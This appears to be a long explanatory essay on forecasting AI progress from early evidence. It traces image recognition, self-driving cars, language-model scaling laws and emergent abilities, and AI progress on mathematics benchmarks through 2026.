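LeCun's network was soon put to use, and at one point it read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Few people took this as a sign that neural networks would soon recognise almost anything, and they had decent reasons. When LeCun and others tried larger and more complex images, the networks did badly. Support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method, read digits about as accurately, so results on digits couldn't show which method would go further. In 1993, according to Hugging Face, researchers used an early relative of today's scaling laws, fitting curves to errors on small training sets to predict errors on large ones, but a curve fitted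 to digits couldn't predict how well a network would do on photographs.

Researchers can now measure much of what held the early networks back. A second digit network that LeCun's group built in 1989 had 9,760 weights and took three days to train. A laptop can now train a close copy in 90 seconds. Modern training methods reduce the copy's error rate from about 4% to 1.6%, and also using seven times as many training digits reduces it to 1.25%. Reducing it much further would take a larger network, which the computers of 1989 couldn't have trained in a reasonable time.

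### ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began collecting photographs for a much larger dataset, ImageNet, in 2007. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She first planned to pay students to label the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labeled them in two years. The finished dataset had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

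Li then started an annual competition using 1,000 of the categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for any existing method. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network. Its top five guesses included the right label for 85% of the test images, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner's.

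AlexNet's design was close to that of LeCun's networks from the 1990s:

| | LeCun's digit network, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Adjustable weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Hardware | one ordinary processor | two graphics chips |

Someone forecasting AlexNet in 1998 would have had to expect that video game chips would become good at training networks, and that thousands of strangers would label photographs online for a few cents each. Understanding AI treats the episode as a warning against conventional wisdom. That is a little unfair to the sceptics, who were right about the networks people could build in 2008 but mistook a shortage of data and computing power for a flaw in the method. The flat scores of 2010 and 2011 were also misleading, because nobody had yet entered a large neural network.

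### Whether better image scores carried over

ImageNet scores kept rising after 2012, and some researchers worried that people were just tuning their programs to the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with a new test of 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers selected the photographs under the original instructions.

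Every program did worse, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83% to 72%, counting only its first guess. But the ranking hardly changed, and the scores closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A program that was ten points better on the old test was therefore about eleven points better on the new one. If the later programs had only adapted to the old images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the old scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest candidate photographs. So the benchmark reliably showed which program was better, but a score such as 83% depended on small choices about which pictures to include. Claims that computers had passed human accuracy relied on such scores.

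The new test still used the same 1,000 labels. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks on tasks closer to practical use. They retrained each of 19 networks, with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83%, on six tasks that specialists had set up for particular purposes. For networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the table gives the average gain on each task, on a 100-point scale, for every ten points gained on ImageNet.

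| Task | Gain for ten more ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Finding proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in wildlife camera pictures | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Detecting cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 |

For eye disease, at least, the flat results weren't due to a lack of room for improvement. The winner of a public competition had scored 0.936 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with doctors. Fang and colleagues improved their results by using larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures, but with these changes an older network and a newer one with a better ImageNet score both reached 0.896.

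Earlier work had found steady gains on other collections of web photographs, so ImageNet seems to predict success on pictures like its own. The 2012 change from older methods to large neural networks carried over to almost every kind of image, but many later refinements carried over to far fewer. A forecaster in 2022 who gave each later point of ImageNet accuracy the same weight as those gained in 2012 would have expected too much.

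### Driving demonstrations, 1987 to 2007

Driving has the longest gap between a convincing demonstration and ordinary use. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour.

Two years later Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. It received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser picture from a laser rangefinder. These fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 45 outputs, each representing a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on simulated roads. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre a second, slower than walking pace.

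Later versions learned from a few minutes of a person's driving and could steer at 70 miles an hour on a highway. But a good driver stays in the lane, so the training data had no examples of how to get back into it. Pomerleau had to shift the camera images to make it look as if the van had drifted, and pair them with the right steering correction. More ordinary driving wouldn't have helped much, because drivers rarely make such corrections.

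In 1995 another Carnegie Mellon program steered a minivan for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States. Researchers worked the pedals, and a person still had to steer for about 50 miles.

The American defence research agency DARPA then ran a series of races. In 2004 no vehicle got further than eight miles into a desert course of about 140 miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. The winner was Stanley, from a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun, who had earlier written NeuroChess. In 2007 six of eleven finalists completed about 60 miles on a closed air base with junctions and moving traffic, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. This was remarkable progress in three years, but the 2005 and 2007 courses were both toy domains, because the first had no oncoming traffic and the second had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

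Google hired Thrun and other veterans of the races and began its own project in 2009, which later became Waymo. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

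### Performance and competence

Brooks (2017), a roboticist who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, described the mistake behind many such forecasts. People see how well a machine does a particular task (its *performance*) and infer a wider ability (*competence*), as they do with each other. This is usually reliable with people. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer questions about either.

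Current AI models can describe the photograph and answer the questions, so the gap Brooks described was not permanent. He was still right that a program's ability to caption the photograph wasn't, on its own, evidence that it could answer the questions.

A ride in a driverless car invites the same mistake. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. A person who drives that well can probably also deal with a flooded road or a policeman's hand signals. For a machine, the ride is much weaker evidence. If a car makes no mistakes in n miles, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its error rate is below

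3 ÷ n per mile.

A flawless ten-mile ride therefore shows only that the car makes fewer than one mistake every 3.3 miles on similar roads.

### Rare situations and required reliability

A driverless car has to meet a far higher standard. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, a distance that would take a typical driver roughly 6,000 years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to drive that far.

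Testing driverless cars is slow, and so is finding out what to fix. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation each occur once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles, which is far too often to ignore. After ten million miles of testing, a fleet will have had about 100 such encounters but seen only about 95 of the kinds, so the next encounter will be of a new kind about 90% of the time. Even if engineers fix every problem they find, the cars will still fail in new ways at almost the same rate. The average drive may look excellent throughout, so average skill was a poor guide to when driverless cars would be ready.

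LeCun's digit reader had an easier task because it could leave unclear digits to a clerk. Driverless taxis can similarly ask remote staff for advice, but Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that this help ran short on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests came at once that cars blocked junctions while waiting for answers.

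In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars that each need one minute of help an hour, 14 helpers can just about keep up. If a power cut makes every car need a minute of help every five minutes, the company suddenly needs 160 helpers.

In another of Brooks's examples, a delivery lorry was unloading outside his house on a steep, narrow street, with a long load sticking out beyond its side. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he walked towards it to make it back up. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. Neither incident involved a crash, so a count of injuries would not include either.

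### The forecasts and the position in late 2026

Brooks has kept a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that industry executives made in or before 2017. By the start of 2026, 18 had fallen due and, by his count, none had come true. Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so a forecast of a small driverless taxi service by about 2020 would have been right. But most of the executives had promised much more, and Brooks applies a strict standard that doesn't count a car as driverless if it relies on remote staff.

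In October 2023 California suspended the permit of Waymo's main rival, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed the service in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented the removal of robotaxis from the streets as vindicating the sceptics, and quoted a warning from Brooks that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". But Waymo kept running and no AI winter came, so one company's failure was poor evidence about the technology, as one good ride had been earlier.

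Brooks had made his own dated predictions in 2018, when many people thought him very pessimistic. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. In his 2025 update he wrote that Waymo already had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he didn't quite call his prediction wrong, because people were still helping the cars and the choice of stopping places was limited. For a passenger, though, the service had arrived years before his date. He also predicted that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He looks likely to be right about that, since Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026.

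In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so this is enough driving to make the comparison convincing. On the streets where they operate, the cars have passed the safety standard that mattered most, about 31 years after the trip across America. The wider promise of a driverless car that anyone can buy and send anywhere has not yet been met.

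The same month, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Dickmanns had chosen a motorway in 1987 because keeping to a lane there takes little skill. But at 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly 300 metres in ten seconds, so it can't safely stop in its lane and wait for advice when something unfamiliar appears.

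## Small language models and the extrapolation of scale, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 a team at Facebook published a set of toy questions that each tested one reasoning skill. The same year Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, published small-scale experiments in which he trained networks to continue a text character by character. Most of what the networks produced was nonsense, but they turned out to be a better early sign of later AI capabilities than the toy questions, which had looked more like a path to machines that understand text.

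### Facebook's toy questions

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, 20 sets of questions about short generated stories. A simulation generated the stories by moving characters and objects around a tiny world, usually with four characters, six places, three objects and a vocabulary of 150 words. In one story, John picks up an apple, goes to the office and then the kitchen, and drops it. The program being tested had to say where the apple was before the kitchen. Other sets tested counting, negation, simple deduction and, with SHRDLU in mind, the positions of coloured blocks.

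Weston and colleagues counted 95% correct as a pass. Their best program, a *memory network*, stored each sentence and learned to pick out the ones that mattered for the question. It passed 16 of the 20 sets, but only because its training data marked the relevant sentences. The team thought any program that fully understood language would have to pass, but that a program could pass without being close to full reasoning. They also told researchers to test their methods on real text.

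*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced EntNet, the first network to pass all 20 sets of questions, with an average error of 0.5%. It needed 10,000 training questions for each set, and with 1,000 it failed 15 of them. The researchers also tested EntNet on the Children's Book Test, in which a program reads 20 sentences from a real book and picks the missing word in the next one from ten choices. EntNet chose correctly 48% of the time for names and 54% for common nouns, while an old method that counts word sequences got 58% on the nouns. Removing some of EntNet's parts improved its results, but it still trailed the best systems.

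Other researchers found ways to pass the toy questions with little understanding. *Reading Comprehension using Entity-based Memory Network* (2016) points out that anyone could reach 100% by working out the simulation's rules. In *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017), Palm, Paquet and Winther found that their network could pass every set with a single step of comparing facts, although the hardest questions should have needed three. They suspected it might be using superficial patterns.

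A memory network got every conversation right in a separate bAbI collection of practice conversations. *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (2017) describes a new version of the collection with the hesitations and corrections of ordinary speech, such as "We will be uhm eight". On this version, the network's accuracy at working out the customer's request fell to 28%, according to *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation in task-oriented dialogue* (2018). Training the network on the new version raised its accuracy only to 53%.

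The designers deliberately left out background knowledge. They also released a copy of the questions with the English words scrambled so that people couldn't read them, and thought a good learning method should do about as well on that version. This was a sensible way to test learning separately from stored facts, but it had the same drawback as Winograd's table of blocks.

Part of the method used on bAbI carried over to systems that can read ordinary text, even though the programs that passed the toy questions could not read such text. Memory networks weighed stored sentences by their relevance to a question. This is closely related to *attention*, the central mechanism of the *transformer*, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have used since.

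### Networks that predicted the next character

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) describes recurrent networks trained only to predict the next character of a text. A recurrent network processes text in order and updates a set of numbers after each character. During training on *War and Peace*, one network first produced random letters, then words separated by spaces, then short common words, and eventually names and quotation marks in sensible places. Another, trained on the source code of the Linux operating system, produced neatly indented code that did nothing useful.

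Karpathy's post on recurrent neural networks went viral (Thomas, 2025, *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*). Someone who shared it on a forum wrote that "strong AI may be near" (*[link] The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*). A commenter praised the network for balancing its brackets but thought it understood the code no better than a program that counts which words follow which. This was a fair description of the output, but *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) found units inside such networks that tracked whether the text was within quotation marks, or how long the current line was, which nobody had programmed and which a word counter lacks.

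*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), from OpenAI, reported a unit that tracked something closer to meaning. The researchers trained a similar network for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, and one of its 4,096 units, which became known as the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was favourable. A classifier using only that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. Fixing the unit at a positive value made the network write mostly positive reviews, and a negative value had the opposite effect.

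The network was much less impressive on other kinds of text. It did poorly at judging whether two descriptions of pictures meant similar things, and it was slightly worse than a simple word-counting method on reviews of local businesses. It was reasonable at the time to see it as a clever way to analyse product reviews. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever thought the training text was too narrow and the network too small, so they changed both and kept the task of predicting text.

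### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, trained on eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted for. In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues explained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* why they expected this training to teach more than grammar. Web pages contain examples of many tasks, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation, and a network that predicts the text of such pages well has to learn something about translating.

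GPT-2 took the Children's Book Test without any training for it.

| System | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Counting word sequences | 44% | 58% |
| EntNet, general version | 48% | 54% |
| EntNet, simplified version | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 89% | 93% |

The network from Henaff's team, which was built to track characters in a story, scored far below GPT-2, which had only learned to predict web pages. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a different portion of the questions because one of the test books was in its training data, but this can't explain such a large difference.

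OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2's reading, translation and summarising as rudimentary, but OpenAI withheld the full model because people might misuse it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, a charge that Lowe's *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses. OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It had worried too early about this particular model but was largely right about where such models were heading. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, followed in 2020. It scored 81.5 out of 100 on a test of answering questions in conversation, up from GPT-2's 55. Neither model had been trained for the task.

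Many experts still didn't see GPT-3 as a step towards anything general. In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of neural networks, gave it a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued it by writing that the person was now dead. Yann LeCun, whose digit reader had been an early success for neural networks, compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that year that larger models would keep gaining abilities nobody had designed, and this forecast has held up much better. LeCun had a point that text prediction wouldn't be enough by itself, since later models also needed reinforcement learning, but those models still start as transformers trained to predict text.

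Karpathy's 2015 demonstration was weak evidence of what larger networks could do, because it is hard to predict that from a single network. The evidence was much better by 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and performance rose fairly steadily with size across a range of tasks, without anyone adding a component for each skill.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, data or computing power. Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its *loss*, where lower is better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

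A common form is

L = E + A ÷ C^a

L is the loss and C is the computing used in training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is the avoidable part of the loss when C is 1, and a determines how quickly the avoidable part shrinks as C grows.

Suppose a laboratory trains three small models, using 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing, and gets losses of 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If each further increase brings half the gain of the last one, the loss will eventually settle at 1.5, so E is 1.5 and A is 2. The avoidable part halves whenever computing grows a hundredfold, so a is log 2 ÷ log 100, or about 0.15. For a model with a million units of computing, the formula predicts

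1.5 + 2 ÷ 1,000,000^0.15 ≈ 1.75.

If the middle run had come out at 2.52 instead of 2.50, the prediction would have been 1.72, so a small measurement error has a limited effect. Leaving out E has a larger effect, since assuming that each hundredfold increase would cut the whole loss by a fifth, as the second one did, would have given a prediction of 1.6.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) showed that such curves were common. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, used about 50 years of graphics-chip time to train networks on translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of training data. Doubling the data lowered a word-prediction model's loss by only about 4%, so halving the loss would have taken nearly 40,000 times as much data. Better network designs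 shifted the curve down but didn't make it steeper.

Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets, provided the datasets were large enough. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, their image networks did no better than guessing, so researchers could not have used an experiment that small to tell which design was better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI, with models from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. When they divided the computing well between model size and data, the loss followed

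L = (310,000,000 ÷ C)^0.05

where one unit of C is a day's work for a computer doing a million billion operations a second. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one unit and 1.88 for a thousand. In other words, the smaller model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and the larger one among about seven. Kaplan and colleagues had left out E, and noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually. GPT-3 nevertheless came close to the trend a few months later. Jones's experiments with Hex, the following year, found similarly smooth curves for a board game.

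The formula was a worse guide to how to spend the money. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that ten times as much computing should go into a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted

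L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's existing model Gopher had 280 billion weights and had seen 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. With roughly the same computing, a model of 70 billion weights could see 1.4 trillion tokens and reach 1.94. Hoffmann's team built this model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions where Gopher had scored 60%.

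Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to details that matter mainly in small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including how to count the weights and how carefully to tune the training settings for each size. Kaplan's small runs therefore correctly predicted that larger models would improve, but gave the wrong recipe for building them. As a result, several companies spent large sums on undertrained models.

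### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a more demanding forecast. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a formula with an E term to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

The company also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The ordinary score would have been little use for this because small models fail most of the problems. OpenAI instead let the models try each problem many times and averaged the logarithms of their success rates. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100 and then to one in ten, the logarithm rises by the same amount each time. A test that allows one attempt per problem would probably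 show only failures until the last stage.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the results for one group of 23 problems, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other five groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

OpenAI made this forecast before GPT-4's training finished, and it covered working programs as well as loss. But the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because its small models almost never solved them, and problems like those would matter most to anyone worried about a new and dangerous ability. OpenAI's report also describes a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model could judge a past bet by the odds instead of the outcome, but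 GPT-4 did very well.

### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums, while the 13-billion-weight version did much better. If dangerous abilities appear like this, people won't be able to predict them by testing today's models.

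Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules often caused the jumps. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, its chance of a fully correct answer is p^10. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in computing halves the model's error rate on a single step.

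| Computing | Correct on one step | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 77.6% |

Performance on single steps improves most between the first two rows, while the score for whole answers barely changes. On a test of 100 questions, the second model would more likely than not get none right, and a researcher would conclude that it had no ability.

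Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. Using many more test questions, they found that the smaller models did better than chance. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing strict scoring rules.

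Their argument helps explain the jumps, but jumps can still be harmful. Someone trying to break into a computer usually needs every step to work, so the right-hand column is the one that matters in practice. It is useful to measure the middle column as well, which is easy for arithmetic, where each digit has a right answer, but much harder for tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance. Softer scoring rules also don't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work on improvements that stayed abrupt, and its own results show that steady improvement on a task is less common than steady improvement in loss.

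### From loss to abilities

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had trained models of up to about seven billion weights. Scores rose predictably as the loss fell on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped late, were too noisy to use, or showed no trend.

The results also depended on how researchers set up the test. One project found that scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell as the loss decreased, while another found a clean upward trend on the same set. The first project used fewer answer choices, among other differences. In another case, researchers compared two training datasets, and the one that seemed better for answering questions changed when they measured the loss on different text.

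The figure of 39% probably makes forecasting look harder than it is for large models. Some of the tasks may have been too difficult for models this small, just as Hestness's image networks had too few pictures to learn from. On one reading test, one project showed no trend because the losses of the models it compared were too similar, and a trend appeared in the project with a wider range of losses. But a forecaster looking only at small models can't easily tell whether performance on a task will never improve or just hasn't improved yet.

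*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that task scores can follow simple formulas when one team controls the whole experiment. The relation between computing and scores is much noisier across models from different developers, partly because of *post-training*, the further training that follows text prediction. Two models that used similar amounts of computing can have very different abilities if one developer does post-training better. An outsider who knows only how much computing a rival's next model will use is therefore in a worse position to predict its abilities than OpenAI was with GPT-4.

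### Choosing between methods with small runs

Many developers only need to predict which of two ways of building a large model will work better, which is usually easier than predicting exactly how good the model will be. In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 25 different collections of text. They then compared pairs of collections to see whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the better collection for models with a billion weights in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave more accurate predictions for the same amount of computation.

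This resembles the ImageNet result, where a new set of photographs changed the programs' scores but hardly changed their order. However, the larger models were less than seven times the size of the small ones, and the predictions were still wrong in one comparison out of five. Magnusson's team also found that the probability a small model gave to the correct answer was often a better predictor than whether it chose that answer, for the same reason that OpenAI used success rates in its coding forecast.

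Small experiments can also fail because researchers try too few training settings, such as how much to change a model's weights after each error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million weights and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. They couldn't find a usable scaling law when they tried four or 16 combinations of settings for each model size. A scaling law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

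Their explanation is that good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding a good combination for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A researcher who makes a few tries at each size could easily conclude that a method only works at large scale. Their smallest models trained in under an hour on one graphics chip, so they could search thoroughly. But they were predicting loss, and relied on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities. Predicting loss helps somewhat in choosing a method, but it doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached.

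Even toy tasks like bAbI can predict something useful about large models if researchers choose and check them carefully. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Michael Poli and colleagues, 2024) tested small networks on artificial sequence tasks. In one, a network sees pairs such as "a 3, b 7, c 1", then sees "b" again and has to answer 7. Other tasks involved copying selected items, ignoring noise and compressing a sequence.

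Poli's team then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to seven billion weights, to test whether results on the exercises predicted performance on real text. Designs that did better on the exercises generally reached a lower loss with the same amount of computing. The team used the exercises to find new designs that combined parts of several existing ones, and these beat a strong version of the transformer at the sizes it tested.

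Poli's exercises were even more artificial than Facebook's bAbI stories, so realism can't explain why they worked better. Poli was asking a narrower question, namely which design could store and retrieve information most efficiently. All the designs would later get their background knowledge from the same kind of text. Passing bAbI was supposed to be a step towards understanding, but EntNet had no other source for the knowledge it lacked. Poli also measured how scores on the exercises related to the performance of large models, instead of assuming a relation. Somebody will have to measure it again if designers start tuning networks to his exercises, as they did with bAbI.

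## From competition problems to open problems in mathematics, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the best language model solved about one in 15 problems from American high-school mathematics contests. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. A wider ability followed a narrow one faster here than in any other case in this history, and most forecasters had expected it to take much longer.

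### School problems and the MATH benchmark

In 2021, OpenAI published 8,500 school math word problems, each needing two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Its best system wrote 100 solutions to each problem, used a second network to pick the most promising one, and got 55% right. GPT-4 got 92% right in March 2023.

MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the same year, is much harder. Its problems come from contests for the best high-school students, and the answers are short enough for a program to mark. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, while the best language model scored 6.9%. At least one person told the team the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

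Larger models scored only slightly higher. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights scored 5.4% and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, or about 10^35 weights, far more than anyone could build. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better methods as well as larger models.

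In June 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion weights, scored 50.3% on MATH. Google had started from an existing model of the same size that scored 8.8%. The GPT-2 trend would have predicted about 10%, close to what size alone achieved. Further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised the score to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having the model solve each problem many times and taking its most common answer. This helps because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 95%, which left little room for MATH to measure further progress.

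### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best school students six problems over two days and asks for full proofs. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into code. AlphaProof used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searched for moves. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get nine hours for all six.

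A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold, but neither solved the sixth problem.

Epoch AI, a research group, published a harder benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems that could take a specialist hours or days, with answers that a program could check. At the time, models solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expected it to be several years before AI could solve the ones he saw. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a score of 25% for its o3 model, but the company had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI released. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 40% on the first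 three of the benchmark's four levels.

### The case against extrapolating from competitions

Sceptics in 2024 and 2025 had good reasons to think that these results were weak evidence of research ability. A contest problem has a solution of a page or two, which the organisers already know and a gifted teenager can find in about an hour and a half. Knowing that such a solution exists helps a solver rule out any approach that seems to need a new theory. The problems also resemble thousands of earlier ones, so a program trained on those may only have to recognise which familiar trick applies.

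In research, the statement to be proved may be false, the proof may run to hundreds of pages, and the necessary tools may not exist. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need "a new type of mathematics", or at least an undiscovered link between separate areas (quoted in Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

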